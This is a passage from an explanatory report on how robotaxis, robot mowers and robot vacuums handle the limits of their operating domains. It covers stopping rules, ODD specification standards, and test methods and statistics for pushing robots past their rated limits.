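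Dark traffic lights were within the design domain, since Waymo had designed the cars to handle them. But the design relied on someone answering the cars' confirmation requests quickly. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and waiting for an answer might take only a few seconds, but the same precaution can block a street when the fleet is large.

During the power cut, Waymo eventually ordered the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests by dealing with their common cause, but it also leaves more decisions to the car when human drivers are behaving unpredictably. A time limit would also be useful. The car would send its request before entering the junction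 and look for a place to pull over if no answer came within perhaps 20 seconds.

### When pulling over is the wrong stop

A robotaxi badly hurt a pedestrian by pulling over in the same city in October 2023. A car with a human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of the robotaxi, which was run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres.

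The car's software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which clearing the lane is usually sensible. But the car had already come to a stable stop, and moving again, which should have reduced the risk, caused further injury. In November, Cruise recalled its cars to change the software so that they would stay where they were after similar crashes.

An engineer who knew only the Cruise case might make every robotaxi stop dead and wait for help. One who knew only the power cut might make every robotaxi clear the road. A better rule has to weigh the harm on both sides. Let $p$ be the probability that somebody is under or against the car, $H$ the harm of moving in that case, and $B$ the harm of blocking the lane. Pulling over is better only if

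$$pH < B, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{B}{H}.$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should pull over only when the chance that doing so would drag someone is below one in 10,000. The chance is far lower than that at a traffic light that has lost power, with no collision, but far higher after the car has hit a pedestrian.

The formula's accuracy depends on the car's estimate of $p$, and the Cruise car misclassified the crash. After a collision that may have involved a person, a robotaxi should therefore stay still until somebody has checked underneath it. A remote assistant may be unable to do this with outward-facing cameras. $B$ also grows the longer the car stands there, so a stopping rule has to account for what happens after the stop.

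### Where remote driving should be allowed

A car that loses its remote operator halfway through roadworks can fall back only on the automated system that needed the operator's help. Brettin and colleagues call the result an undefined state, in which the car might hit a construction worker or brake too hard for the vehicle behind.

They propose to allow remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state J3016 defines, without the link. A separate system on board, built for this purpose alone, would do the stopping. Their example is a motorway with a speed limit of 80 km/h:

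| Weather | Can the automated system drive? | Can the vehicle stop safely without the link? | Remote operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Rain | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Snow | No | No | Not allowed |

An authority might then permit the vehicle on that motorway in summer but not in winter.

The usual approach is to look for roads with good network coverage. Under the proposal, coverage still matters for a smooth trip, but safety no longer depends on it. This is an advantage because the vehicle's maker can't guarantee the connection when it doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them.

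How much the proposal gains depends on how much easier it is to stop than to drive. Stopping is probably easier. A car driving through roadworks may have to interpret temporary signs and a worker's hand signals for several hundred metres, while a car stopping from 30 km/h needs a clear view of only the next 16 metres or so. But the car also has to stop somewhere acceptable, and a narrow lane between barriers may have no such place.

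Brettin and colleagues concede that their stopping system would in effect be a Level 4 system, J3016's term for automation that needs no human fallback within its domain. Companies often use remote operation to avoid the difficulties of building such a system. The proposal also rules out remote operation as a remedy for everything the automation can't do, with possible exceptions such as rescues in natural disasters. Brettin and colleagues make a conceptual argument with a worked example, and they have not tested a vehicle built this way. One of them, Hans, works for a company that would be subject to such a rule.

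According to Brettin and colleagues, German law already requires remotely driven vehicles to have a function for reaching a minimal risk condition, but doesn't specify in detail how it must work. An ISO standard on such manoeuvres, by contrast, treats stopping as part of the automated driving system rather than the job of a separate system. A separate system costs more, but it may still work in situations where the main one fails.

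For a pavement robot, the same rule would forbid an operator to drive it onto a level crossing unless it could get off the tracks without the link. The rule would not have saved the robot in Miami if its drive had failed. It also would not have prevented the Waymo stoppages, because the cars had a connection and could park without help. A late answer leaves a car waiting just as a lost link does, so the stopping system would also need to start when an answer takes too long. The rule also applies to each vehicle separately, and if several hundred robotaxis pull over within a few minutes, some may not find a free stretch of kerb.

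## How to write down a robot's operating limits

The makers of the home robots described so far publish a few numerical limits, such as a maximum slope or step height, and some warnings. Automated cars have standards for describing the whole operational design domain (ODD). Most of the content of these standards would also suit a robot lawn mower, but they don't cover how well the sensors have to work, and home robots often fail because their sensors don't work well enough.

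### What the road standards offer

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts the conditions around an automated car into three groups. Scenery elements, such as roads and traffic lights, have a fixed place. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connections. Dynamic elements move, and include the car itself. Each group is divided into finer attributes. To specify an uphill gradient, a developer goes from scenery to the drivable area, then to its geometry and its longitudinal plane.

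A broad entry in a specification covers every condition of that type. A specification that allows "rainfall" without further detail also allows cloudbursts, so a car that can handle only light rain needs the narrower entry "less than 2.5 mm an hour". Similarly, a vacuum maker that listed only "carpet" would be claiming that its robot can clean every kind of carpet, including black shag.

Attributes can also depend on each other. In ISO's example, a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. An earlier British document, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), used the same two numbers in miles per hour, so they are clearly just an illustration. ISO 34503 drew on PAS 1883, which BSI (2025) has since turned into a guide to applying the ISO standard.

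In April 2025, ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes, released OpenODD, a standard for writing ODDs that computers can read (ASAM, 2025). It defines how to write an ODD in YAML (a plain-text format), as a spreadsheet or in a language for test scenarios, and how to convert between them.

A program can then check a situation against the list. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) converts YAML listings into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. In the paper's example, a parking assistant may park on a curve if it has more than 12 m of space, but not on a hard shoulder that is snowy or has a puddle. The solver therefore rejects a 13 m space on a snowy shoulder. It can also detect a list that contradicts itself, so that no situation could satisfy it. But the program doesn't check whether the description of the situation is accurate, so if a sensor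 mistakes snow for dry asphalt, the program approves a space it should reject.

### What ISO 34503 leaves out

ISO 34503 explicitly excludes the basic test procedures for the attributes and the requirements for monitoring them. PAS 1883 made the same two exclusions in 2020, and the scope of its revision, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, kept them.

Under the ISO standard, the driving system should compare current conditions with its operational design domain (ODD) and forecast an approaching boundary early enough to act. It can then bring the car to a minimal risk condition, ask a person to take over, or continue with reduced performance. Developers also have to demonstrate test procedures for the ODD attributes they use. But the standard doesn't specify how accurately a sensor must measure a gradient, how early the system must forecast a boundary, or what a test should look like.

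A car maker with its own test department can fill this gap, but home robots are sold with many of their problems still in it. Listing dark rugs in the ODD would not have freed the Roomba trapped in a rectangle of dark lines, because its sensor couldn't tell a dark line from a drop. A useful specification for a home robot therefore needs extra columns for the sensor, its error and everything that happens after it trips.

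### From the road to the field

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) adds a category for the work itself, because a tractor changes the ground it drives on, turning stubble into tilled soil, while a car leaves the road unchanged. In this category, an event can change an attribute. For example, the height of the crop falls from 70 to 20 cm when a cutter bar passes. A lawn mower also changes its own operating conditions. If the grass has grown tall during the owner's holiday, the mower's first run shortens it for the second.

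Felske and colleagues also treat anything a specification doesn't list as outside the domain. Once an attribute is listed, everything under it is inside the domain unless a more specific entry narrows it. Under this rule, a mower whose specification doesn't mention ponds is not designed for them. Shakeri's permissive reading instead allows anything left out.

To find gaps, Felske and colleagues write short scenarios and compare them with the list. Their example is a driverless tractor that tills stubble anywhere in Europe unless rain, snow or hail is falling. After considering a scenario in the foothills of the Alps, they limit the slope to 10 per cent. In another scenario, snow is lying on the ground, which the first version allowed because it excluded only falling snow. They later narrow the operating area from Europe to Germany, because collecting data on every European condition would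 be too complex.

Because the tractor is imaginary, the example shows that the method finds gaps in a list, but not that a machine built to the list would be safe. Still, the method takes little enough effort to use for a garden robot. One scenario might be a lawn at seven in the morning, wet with dew, with a paddling pool that wasn't there yesterday. A list that gave only a maximum slope and a rain limit would include neither the dew nor the pool.

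### A worked specification for a lawn mower

The mower in this table and all its figures are hypothetical. It weighs 12 kg and drives at 0.4 m/s. Like the two-wheel-drive example in the section on slopes, it slides at about 23° on dry grass and 16° on wet grass.

| Condition | Design limit | Sensor | Sensing error | Reacts at | Response | End state | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, dry grass | 18° | Tilt sensor | ±2° | 20° | Blades off; backs along its own track, at most twice | Mowing elsewhere, or parked if still too steep | By itself; once parked, by the owner at the mower, with a PIN |
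| Slope, wet grass | 11° | Tilt and rain sensors | ±2°; rain sensor misses dew | 13° | Same as on dry grass | Same as on dry grass | Same as on dry grass |
| Dew | Counts as wet grass | None; uses the clock | Grass may be dry | Sunset to 10 a.m. | Applies the wet-grass limits | Mowing | Not needed |
| Grass height | 10 cm | Current in the blade motor | ±1 cm | 11 cm | Halves its speed | Mowing slowly | Not needed |
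| Battery charge | At least 30% | Voltage and current | ±5 points | 25% | Blades off; drives to the charger | Charging | By itself when full |
| Edge of the lawn | Boundary on the map | Satellite positioning | ±10 cm | 30 cm inside the boundary | Turns | Mowing | Not needed |
| Position signal | Present | Receiver | Up to 1 second late | Loss of signal | Blades and wheels stop | Parked | By itself if the signal returns; otherwise the owner moves it |
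| Lifting | None | Switch in the housing | Misses less than 1 cm | 1 cm | Blades and wheels stop | Parked | By the owner at the mower, with a PIN |
| Person or animal in its path | None | Bumper | Misses small, soft bodies | Contact | Backs away; blades off if still touching after 3 seconds | Mowing elsewhere | By itself |
| Pond | Outside the boundary | None | Not applicable | Never | None | In the water | Probably none |

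Even without the numbers, the last three columns would be useful to a buyer. They show that a lost position signal can strand the mower under a tree for two weeks, while a low battery can strand it only if something blocks the way to the charger. The "Sensor" column shows where the mower relies on its owner. For example, no sensor on board detects a pond, so only a boundary drawn on the map keeps the mower out of it.

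### Reacting before the limit

The reaction limits in the table follow from the other figures. Let $D$ be the design limit, $F$ the point at which the mower fails, $e$ the largest sensing error, and $b$ the amount by which the condition can worsen while the mower reacts and stops. To avoid false trips inside its domain, the mower must not react at a reading below $D+e$. To avoid a missed trip, it has to react at $F-e-b$ or earlier. Both are possible only if

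$$F-D \ge 2e+b.$$

On dry grass, with $F=23^\circ$, $e=2^\circ$ and $b=1^\circ$, the design limit can be at most 18°. At that design limit, the only reaction limit that works is 20°. On wet grass, the same calculation gives a maximum design limit of 11° and a reaction limit of 13°.

The formula also shows how much each improvement would widen the domain. If 0.6° of the sensing error comes from the tilt sensor and 1.4° from holes up to 1 cm deep, a perfect tilt sensor would raise the design limit by only 1.2°. Filling the holes would raise it by 2.8°, so this owner would gain more from doing that than from buying a more expensive mower with a better sensor.

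The specification should also state the assumption behind the allowance $b$. If the mower travels 20 cm while it reacts and stops, $b=1^\circ$ is enough only where the ground steepens by no more than 1° in that distance. At the top of an abrupt bank, the mower may already be sliding when it reacts. The allowance provides the time buffer that ISO asks for when an exit from the ODD is approaching, though ISO gives no figure for it.

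For some robots, the limit does not fit in a single row. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor for humanoids that a university team built with the engineering company Siemens. It warns an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely, which depends on what the robot is doing and holding, whether the floor is slippery, and who is nearby. The team explored combinations of these conditions in simulation, partly because the critical ones are rare. Siemens then demonstrated the monitor on a real robot a little over four feet tall.

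PRISM currently warns a person, which doesn't help when a humanoid is tidying an empty flat. A home robot would itself need to use the monitor to avoid risky situations or keep them short. Yifan Sun, who led the project, expects that robots could eventually do this.

### Why a list of maxima misleads

The table still has a serious fault. Its first two rows link slope to wetness, but it lists slope, grass height and battery charge as if they were independent, even though the wheels and blades draw on the same battery.

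Suppose the battery can deliver 80 watts when full and 60 watts at 30 per cent charge. Driving on level ground takes 10 watts. The blades take 30 watts in short grass and 50 watts in grass 10 cm tall, plus another 10 watts if the grass is wet. With half the drive power lost in the motor and gears, climbing a slope of angle $\theta$ takes a further

$$\frac{mgv\sin\theta}{0.5}\approx 94\sin\theta \ \text{watts}.$$

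The mower can cut slopes up to the angle where it runs out of power or reaches its grip limit (18° or 11°), whichever comes first.

| Battery | Short, dry grass | Tall, dry grass | Short, wet grass | Tall, wet grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18° | 12° | 11° | 6° |
| 30 per cent | 12° | 0° | 6° | Cannot mow |

A list of separate limits for this mower would give slopes up to 18°, grass up to 10 cm, wet or dry, and charge down to 30 per cent. Each limit is correct on its own, but when they are combined, the mower can't move forward with its blades running, even on level ground. The list therefore overstates the design domain, which excludes several combinations of conditions near these limits.

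If the maker prints 18° on the packaging, the figure holds in one of the eight cases. A limit of 6° would hold in six, but it would deter buyers with an 11° bank, which the mower can cut in four of the eight. The maker can write a simple list of limits by leaving out some of the conditions in which the mower works. For example, "Short, dry grass, up to 12°" is true at any charge of 30 per cent or more.

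The mower itself can apply more complicated rules than a buyer would want to read. In a format modelled on the listings of Rafie and colleagues, the link between slope and wetness takes a few lines:

```
basic_limits:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    slope: < 18 deg
    charge: > 30 %
steep_and_wet:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    slope: > 11 deg
    grass: wet
mowing_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - basic_limits
  EXCLUDE_OR:
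    - steep_and_wet
```

The mower can also stay inside the region by slowing down. At half speed, climbing takes half the power, so with a full battery it can cut tall, dry grass on slopes up to the full 18°. This corresponds to ISO's reduced-performance mode, and to the car that slows from 70 to 40 km/h in the rain.

The limit set by grip also needs a wider margin than the limit set by power. A mower that loses its grip on a bank slides towards whatever is below, whereas one that runs out of power stalls, and if its gears hold it, the owner only has to fetch it.

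### Conditions the robot cannot sense

In the tractor example, Felske and colleagues exclude people 2 m tall or more because the imagined software might classify them as trees. This limit accurately describes what the software can do. But a tractor that mistakes a tall man for a tree can't detect that it has left its design domain, and the man doesn't know that the domain excludes him. Unless something else, such as a fence, keeps him out of the field, writing the limit down doesn't protect him.

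Makers have three main ways to deal with a condition the robot can't sense. A warning is the cheapest. TP-Link's note that its vacuum is unsuitable for black floors comes at the end of a troubleshooting page about robots that fall down stairs, so most people who find it there already own the robot. The note also omits how dark a floor has to be and what the robot will do on it. Printing the warning on the box, with a sample of the darkest acceptable shade, would reach buyers while they can still choose another model.

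A boundary on a map is better because the robot obeys it on every run, even if the owner forgets the reason for it. But it also marks everything inside as suitable. ISO applies the same rule to zones on a road map, where everything inside counts as part of the operational design domain (ODD) unless the developer explicitly excludes it. An owner who traces only the edge of the garden has therefore included the pond in the middle. The boundary also doesn't exclude a paddling pool set up after it was drawn, and although it keeps the mower in, it doesn't stop a child from entering the mowing area.

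A better sensor can detect what is there, including objects that arrived that day. It also makes errors, so the specification still needs the row, but the sensor lets you fill in its empty cells. Every buyer pays for the sensor, though. Suppose a company sells 100,000 vacuums, 5,000 of them to homes with black floors. If one affected owner in five heeds a warning and buys something else, 4,000 still have the problem. If three in five draw a boundary, 2,000 do. A sensor that handles nine black floors out of ten leaves 500, but at €3 more per vacuum it costs €300,000, or about €67 for each home it helps.

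These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might reasonably settle for a warning about black floors, where the usual result is an unswept rug. The same calculation can't justify relying on a warning where a missed condition could injure somebody. For dew, the mower in the table has a fourth solution, which is to treat the grass as wet whenever dew is likely. This loses some mowing time on dry mornings but requires neither a new sensor nor an attentive owner.

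### How far the maker has to foresee misuse

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the current machinery safety directive from 20 January 2027. Machines that comply with the current directive and reach the market before that date can stay on sale. *Robotic Mowers*, from the garden machinery federation EGMF, lists the current directive among the main rules for these machines, so mowers should come under the new regulation too. Robot vacuums probably won't, because the regulation exempts household appliances for domestic use to the extent that EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them.

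The regulation defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use in a way not intended in the instructions but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Makers must consider such misuse in both the design and the instructions. They must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through the design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of any remaining risks. So a warning can't replace a measure that the maker could reasonably have built in.

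A robot mower's instructions may tell the owner to mark a steep bank at the edge of the lawn as a no-go zone, but some owners will certainly trace around the whole garden instead because it is quicker. This misuse is predictable, so the tilt sensor has to protect people even when the no-go zone is missing. Protective devices must also not be easy to bypass. A vacuum whose cliff sensors can be defeated with foil would clearly violate this requirement if the regulation covered vacuums.

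The regulation requires self-propelled machinery to brake and stay put safely under all the load, speed, "ground and gradient conditions allowed for", but it sets no maximum slope. On a natural reading, a maker who allows slopes of 24° without excluding wet grass has to ensure safe braking on wet grass at 24°. This gives makers a reason to state narrow limits. But under the clause on misuse, a company can't print a 10° limit in the manual and ignore what happens at 20° if it knows that customers mow banks that steep.

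The "Restart" column also has legal consequences. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard, so the mower may back off a slope and carry on. If autonomous mobile machinery has a remote supervisory function, the supervisor may start or move it only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Under this rule, an owner on holiday could restart a stopped mower from a phone only with a camera view of the lawn. The regulation requires the supervisory function "where relevant", and it is unclear whether that includes small garden mowers.

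The maker's duty covers predictable behaviour, not everything an owner might conceivably do, and the regulation allows for cases where the state of the art prevents a maker from meeting every objective in full. The regulation aims mainly to prevent injury, and also to protect domestic animals and property where appropriate, so a mower that regularly gets stuck may still comply fully if it does so safely.

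### Do homes vary too much for a list?

One objection is that nobody can list everything a robot will meet in a home. The road standards come from an easier setting. The AVSC consortium wrote its early ODD vocabulary (AVSC, 2020) for managed fleets of cars that are "NOT privately owned". A fleet operator chooses the streets and can keep the cars in the depot when it snows. The maker of a robot vacuum has never seen the flat where it will work, and can't narrow its operating domain from Europe to Germany as easily as one can for an imaginary tractor.

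ASAM acknowledges in an early concept paper for OpenODD that a list of attributes can never be exhaustive. It asks instead that every attribute on the agreed list be clearly inside or outside the domain. A home robot's specification can meet that standard because it only has to cover the conditions that affect the machine. Most features of a garden, such as the color of its flowers, don't affect a mower. The objection that no list can be exhaustive is much stronger for a walking humanoid, as it was for listing a robot's limits in a prompt.

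A long list can also turn into a disclaimer. If everything unmentioned lies outside the domain, a company could dismiss any complaint involving something it left off the list, such as curtains. The rule on foreseeable misuse partly prevents this for the machines it covers, since a vacuum maker could hardly claim that curtains were unforeseeable.

Even an incomplete list is much more useful than none, because people can test whether each limit in it is true, which they can't do with a phrase like "suitable for most gardens". Stated limits also let a company sell the machine honestly. From the figures above, the owner of a 14° bank could work out that this mower will cut it in the afternoon, with a full battery and short, dry grass, but not before ten in the morning.

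## How to test a robot at and beyond its limits

A robot mower rated for 18° slopes may cut an 18° bank without trouble. That confirms the rating but doesn't show whether the mower would slide at 19° or keep working up to 30°, which matters to an owner with a 20° bank. To find out, a tester has to run the robot beyond its rated limit until it fails.

A test that ends too early can hide large differences between robots. *Roborock Saros 10R Robot Vacuum Review* (2025) and *Roborock Saros 20 Robot Vacuum Review* (2026), both from the product-testing site RTINGS, give the same maximum threshold height, 3.8 cm. That is the height of the tallest of the four wooden barriers that Jakab (2025) describes in *Test Bench 1.0*. The review site Vacuum Wars kept adding height, and its *Robot Vacuum Threshold Climb Test* reports that the Saros 20 crossed 5.7 cm.

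### Sweeping one condition to failure

In a sweep test, the tester raises one condition in steps and keeps everything else the same. The tester records the setting at which the robot reacts, the setting at which it physically fails, and the margin between them. A working protective stop normally stops the robot before it fails, so the tester needs two series of runs, one with the protection on and one with it off and the robot on a slack safety rope. The Create 3 has settings for turning the protection off. On most vacuums, only the maker can switch off the cliff sensors, but covering them with foil would have the same effect in a laboratory, though it is a bad idea at home.

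The results below are invented for the hypothetical mower, which has a design limit of 18° on dry grass. In the test, it runs without blades on a tilting platform covered in turf.

| Slope | Reacted, out of 10 runs | Slid with the reaction off, out of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 18° | 0 | 0 |
| 19° | 3 | 0 |
| 20° | 9 | 0 |
| 21° | 10 | 0 |
| 22° | 10 | 0 |
| 23° | 10 | 2 |
| 24° | 10 | 9 |

The reaction limit is a range because the tilt reading varies slightly between runs. The mower sometimes turns back at 19° and always does at 21° or more. It first slides at 23°, which leaves a margin of 2°.

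The tester then wets the turf but keeps the rain sensor dry, as dew might. The mower still reacts at about 20°, but it now slides at 16°, so the margin is negative. Tests on dry turf alone would not have revealed this.

The tester has to increase the slope in steps smaller than the gap between the angle at which the mower reliably reacts and the angle at which it starts to slide. With 5° steps, the tester would see the mower react in nine of ten trials and never slide at 20°, then see both reactions and slides at 25°. These results wouldn't show whether the mower reliably reacts before it slides.

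A sweep can also show that a robot stops at obstacles far below its limit. RTINGS found that the Saros 10R may need its owner to mark thresholds on the map. If a threshold isn't marked, the robot doesn't lift its front wheel, and it stops when its bumper touches the barrier. A robot that can climb 3.8 cm may therefore be unable to leave a room with a much lower threshold.

### Slopes and stairs for emergency robots

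The standards organisation ASTM publishes tests for the remote-controlled robots that emergency services send into dangerous places. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2011) describes a square wooden platform, typically 2.4 or 3.6 m on a side, with a grating on top for consistent grip. The platform tilts from 0 to 90° in 5° steps.

At each step, the robot has to drive straight up, diagonally and across the slope, returning to the start each time. Straying from a painted line by more than half the robot's width, touching a wall or failing to finish counts as a fault. Nobody may recharge or repair the robot during the runs. The three directions matter because a robot such as a mower may manage a slope straight up but not across.

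By default, the robot has to complete 10 repetitions with no failures, 20 with at most one, or 30 with at most three. The tester then raises the slope until the robot fails, and records the last setting it passed completely.

The stairs test, ASTM (2011), follows the same procedure on flights of five steps with 20 cm risers. The flights slope at 30, 35, 40 or 45° and have wooden or steel treads, each tested wet and dry. Ten repetitions of all 16 combinations make 160 trips up and down. The result is the steepest flight the robot manages on every chosen surface. Dreame's Cyber X has a stated limit of 42°, so it would have to pass at 40°, and the 45° test would show how it behaves outside its range.

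Both tests go beyond the rated range, since they continue until the robot fails or the apparatus reaches its limit. But the recorded capability is the last setting at which the robot succeeded. A robot that stalls harmlessly at 35° and one that tumbles down the slope at that angle are therefore both recorded at 30°, although testers note the reason for the fault on the form.

The tests also leave out the reaction limit, because a person usually drives the robot from out of sight and earshot. *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends expert operators to capture the best possible performance. A household robot has no operator, so the tester most needs to measure the robot's own decision to stop.

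A newer prototype test, in which autonomous robots have to avoid holes, comes closer. It appears in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022), which lists 39 ground tests, of which 20 were finished standards. The robot has to cross stacks of wooden pallets and pass through doorways set to 120 per cent of its width without falling off the edges. Adding some dark carpet to the pallets would make this a good test for a robot vacuum.

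Tests for legged robots are less advanced. ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026), which covers how legged robots move, was a final draft in May 2026. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* listed no active standards and one proposed standard, on how well a robot withstands disturbances.

### Tests for robot vacuums

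The IEC's performance standard for household cleaning robots, IEC 62885-7, describes how to measure how much dust a robot picks up and how well it covers a furnished room. It sets no minimum results and doesn't deal with safety. These measurements help buyers compare robots under ordinary conditions, but they don't show how a robot behaves outside them.

The technology site CNET built a test room to IEC standards and added its own obstacles. According to Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested*, the best cleaners among the 24 models tested there tended to be the least reliable at avoiding hazards. One robot advertised as having "perfect obstacle avoidance" ran over all six obstacles.

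RTINGS tests vacuums with barriers of 1.3, 1.9, 2.5 and 3.8 cm and notes the first one each robot can't cross. To test clearance under low furniture, it uses six slats that descend from 10.5 to 8.0 cm. These tests find where weaker robots fail, but a good robot passes every barrier and slat without reaching its limit. The barriers can test a robot beyond its rating only if it is rated for less than 3.8 cm.

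The site's obstacle test is more useful for studying stops. *How We Test Robot Vacuums* (Lanctot, 2025) describes a room with shoes, socks, cables and fake pet waste, always in the same places. Over three runs, testers count how often the robot touches an obstacle, avoids one, or gets stuck and needs help. The last count is close to a count of strandings, though it also includes cases where a cable traps the robot without any protective stop.

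Vacuum Wars tests robots on single thresholds, raising the height past the rated limit. Its testers start at 19 mm and add strips of just over 6 mm until the robot can't cross.

| Robot | Rated single threshold | Highest crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Narwal Flow | 30 mm | 32 mm |
| Dreame Aqua10 Ultra Roller | 42 mm | 44 mm |
| MOVA V70 Ultra Complete | 45 mm | 51 mm |
| MOVA Z60 Ultra | 48 mm | 51 mm |

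All four robots met their ratings, but none crossed a barrier much higher than its rating. The Aqua10 crossed 44 mm but failed with one more strip, at about 50 mm, so its limit is only 2 to 8 mm above its rating. If an owner underestimates the height of a doorstep by a few millimetres, the robot could fail to cross it.

Vacuum Wars does not publish the number of attempts at each height, and the Saros 20 needed some repositioning at 57 mm. Its results also do not distinguish robots that turned away from a barrier they couldn't climb from robots that got stuck on it. To an owner who is away at work, that difference matters more than another 3 mm of climbing height. Vacuum Wars buys the robots it tests, but it earns commissions on sales.

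### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a robot fails on a fraction $p$ of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
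| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

For large $n$, the bound is roughly $3/n$. Showing a failure rate below 5 per cent takes 59 runs if none fail, but 93 if one does.

In the mower example, ten runs at 22° without a slide are compatible with a true sliding rate of up to 26 per cent at that angle, so the 2° margin is less certain than it looks. RTINGS records whether a vacuum always avoided pet waste, but its three runs, each past one deposit on bare floor and one on carpet, give only six encounters. Avoiding the waste all six times is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

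ASTM's default aims to show 80 per cent reliability with 85 per cent confidence. A robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a failure, so ten clean runs give 89 per cent confidence that a robot is at least that reliable. Three failures in 30 runs give 88 per cent confidence.

These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. If a robot that fails once in ten runs may continue to 20, and then to 30, it has three chances to pass. A robot with exactly 80 per cent reliability then passes about 19.5 per cent of the time, so the confidence drops to about 80 per cent. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) gives 80 per cent confidence for the same repetition counts, possibly for this reason, though the slides give no reason.

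Eighty per cent reliability may be acceptable for a robot that spares a firefighter a dangerous trip, but it is far too low for a climbing vacuum that uses the stairs twice a day. To show that such a machine falls less than once in 1,000 flights of stairs, its maker needs 2,995 flights without a fall. A company could easily run that test. At 27 seconds per flight, the time reported for Dreame's prototype, it would take about 22 hours of climbing, plus charging time.

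Staircases vary, so 3,000 runs on one staircase establish a failure rate only for one robot on that staircase. The next house may have wedge-shaped steps. Ten runs on each of 300 staircases would be much more informative, even though the formula does not distinguish between the two tests.

### Four measures to report together

A count of failures is not enough for a robot with a protective stop, because a robot that never leaves its charger has no accidents. Testers should report at least four figures:

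- **Missed trips**, as a share of the robot's encounters with a hazard.
- **False trips** per hour of use.
- **Strandings** per hour of use.
- **Time to recovery**: the time from a protective stop until the robot is working again, including any wait for a person.

Suppose a robot vacuum runs for 1,000 hours in homes with stairs and dark rugs, and approaches a staircase 5,000 times. Its maker then raises the cliff sensors' threshold so that they trip more easily. A trip that clears by itself delays the robot by 10 seconds, while a stranded robot stays idle for three hours until its owner comes. All these numbers are invented.

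| Measure | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trips | 5 (0.1%) | 1 (0.02%) |
| False trips per hour | 0.2 | 2 |
| Strandings per hour | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Average time to recovery | 52 seconds | 10 minutes |

Raising the threshold prevents four falls but adds 380 strandings, and the time robots spend waiting for their owners rises from 60 hours to 1,200. The median time to recovery stays at 10 seconds because most stops still clear by themselves, so reporting only the median would hide the problem. A maker may still prefer the higher threshold, but if the strandings lead even a few owners to tape foil over the sensors, there could be more falls than before.

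The Saros 10R has a mild version of this trade-off. On the "Sensitive" obstacle-avoidance setting, it keeps further away from objects but may miss large areas and may not climb from bare floor onto carpet. RTINGS had to switch off obstacle avoidance for its carpet tests of the Saros 20 because the robot was steering around the larger debris it was supposed to pick up.

### Combined conditions

A sweep changes one condition at a time, but in the hypothetical mower example, slope, grass and battery charge interact. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination ten times would take more than 10,000 runs.

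Pairwise testing covers every pair of values at least once. For ten such conditions, six well-chosen combinations are enough. With four conditions it takes five, out of a possible 16:

| Test | Grass | Height | Battery | Tyres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | Tall | Full | New |
| 2 | Wet | Short | 30% | Worn |
| 3 | Dry | Tall | 30% | Worn |
| 4 | Dry | Short | Full | Worn |
| 5 | Dry | Short | 30% | New |

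Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. For example, if a mower stalls whenever the grass is tall and the battery is low, it will stall in test 3.

The method can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Based on its power figures, the hypothetical mower would pass all five tests on level ground but couldn't mow wet, tall grass at 30 per cent charge, where it needs 70 watts and the battery supplies 60. Covering every combination of three values takes eight tests here instead of five, and the extra three are worth running when several conditions affect the same battery.

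A single run of each test reveals only gross failures. The tester has to repeat each combination to estimate how often it fails, and the table of clean runs applies to each combination separately.

### Dirty sensors and new software

RTINGS buys its robots from ordinary shops, so manufacturers can't send it specially prepared ones. But the robots it tests are new and clean, while a robot in someone's home may have three years of dust on its cliff sensors.

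A tester can vary dirt in steps, like any other test condition, by covering a sensor with films that block 10, 20, 30 per cent of the light and so on, and repeating the runs over dark carpet and at a stair edge. A second series should use films that scatter light, since a dirty cover can cause missed trips as well as false ones. To test the effect of wear, the tester could compare new tyres with a set taken from a mower after two summers. Ideally, a few robots would also run for several hundred hours in real homes before the tests, because artificial dirt may not behave like pet hair and kitchen grease.

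Software also affects test results. The Saros 20 has the same obstacle-sensing hardware as the Saros 10R but avoids obstacles much less reliably, which RTINGS attributes to the software. ASTM requires a complete retest after any change to a robot's configuration. A vacuum maker that sends out frequent updates is unlikely to do that, but it could rerun a short set of stair and carpet tests before each update. Reviewers could print the software version next to their results.

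### From a stated domain to test scenarios

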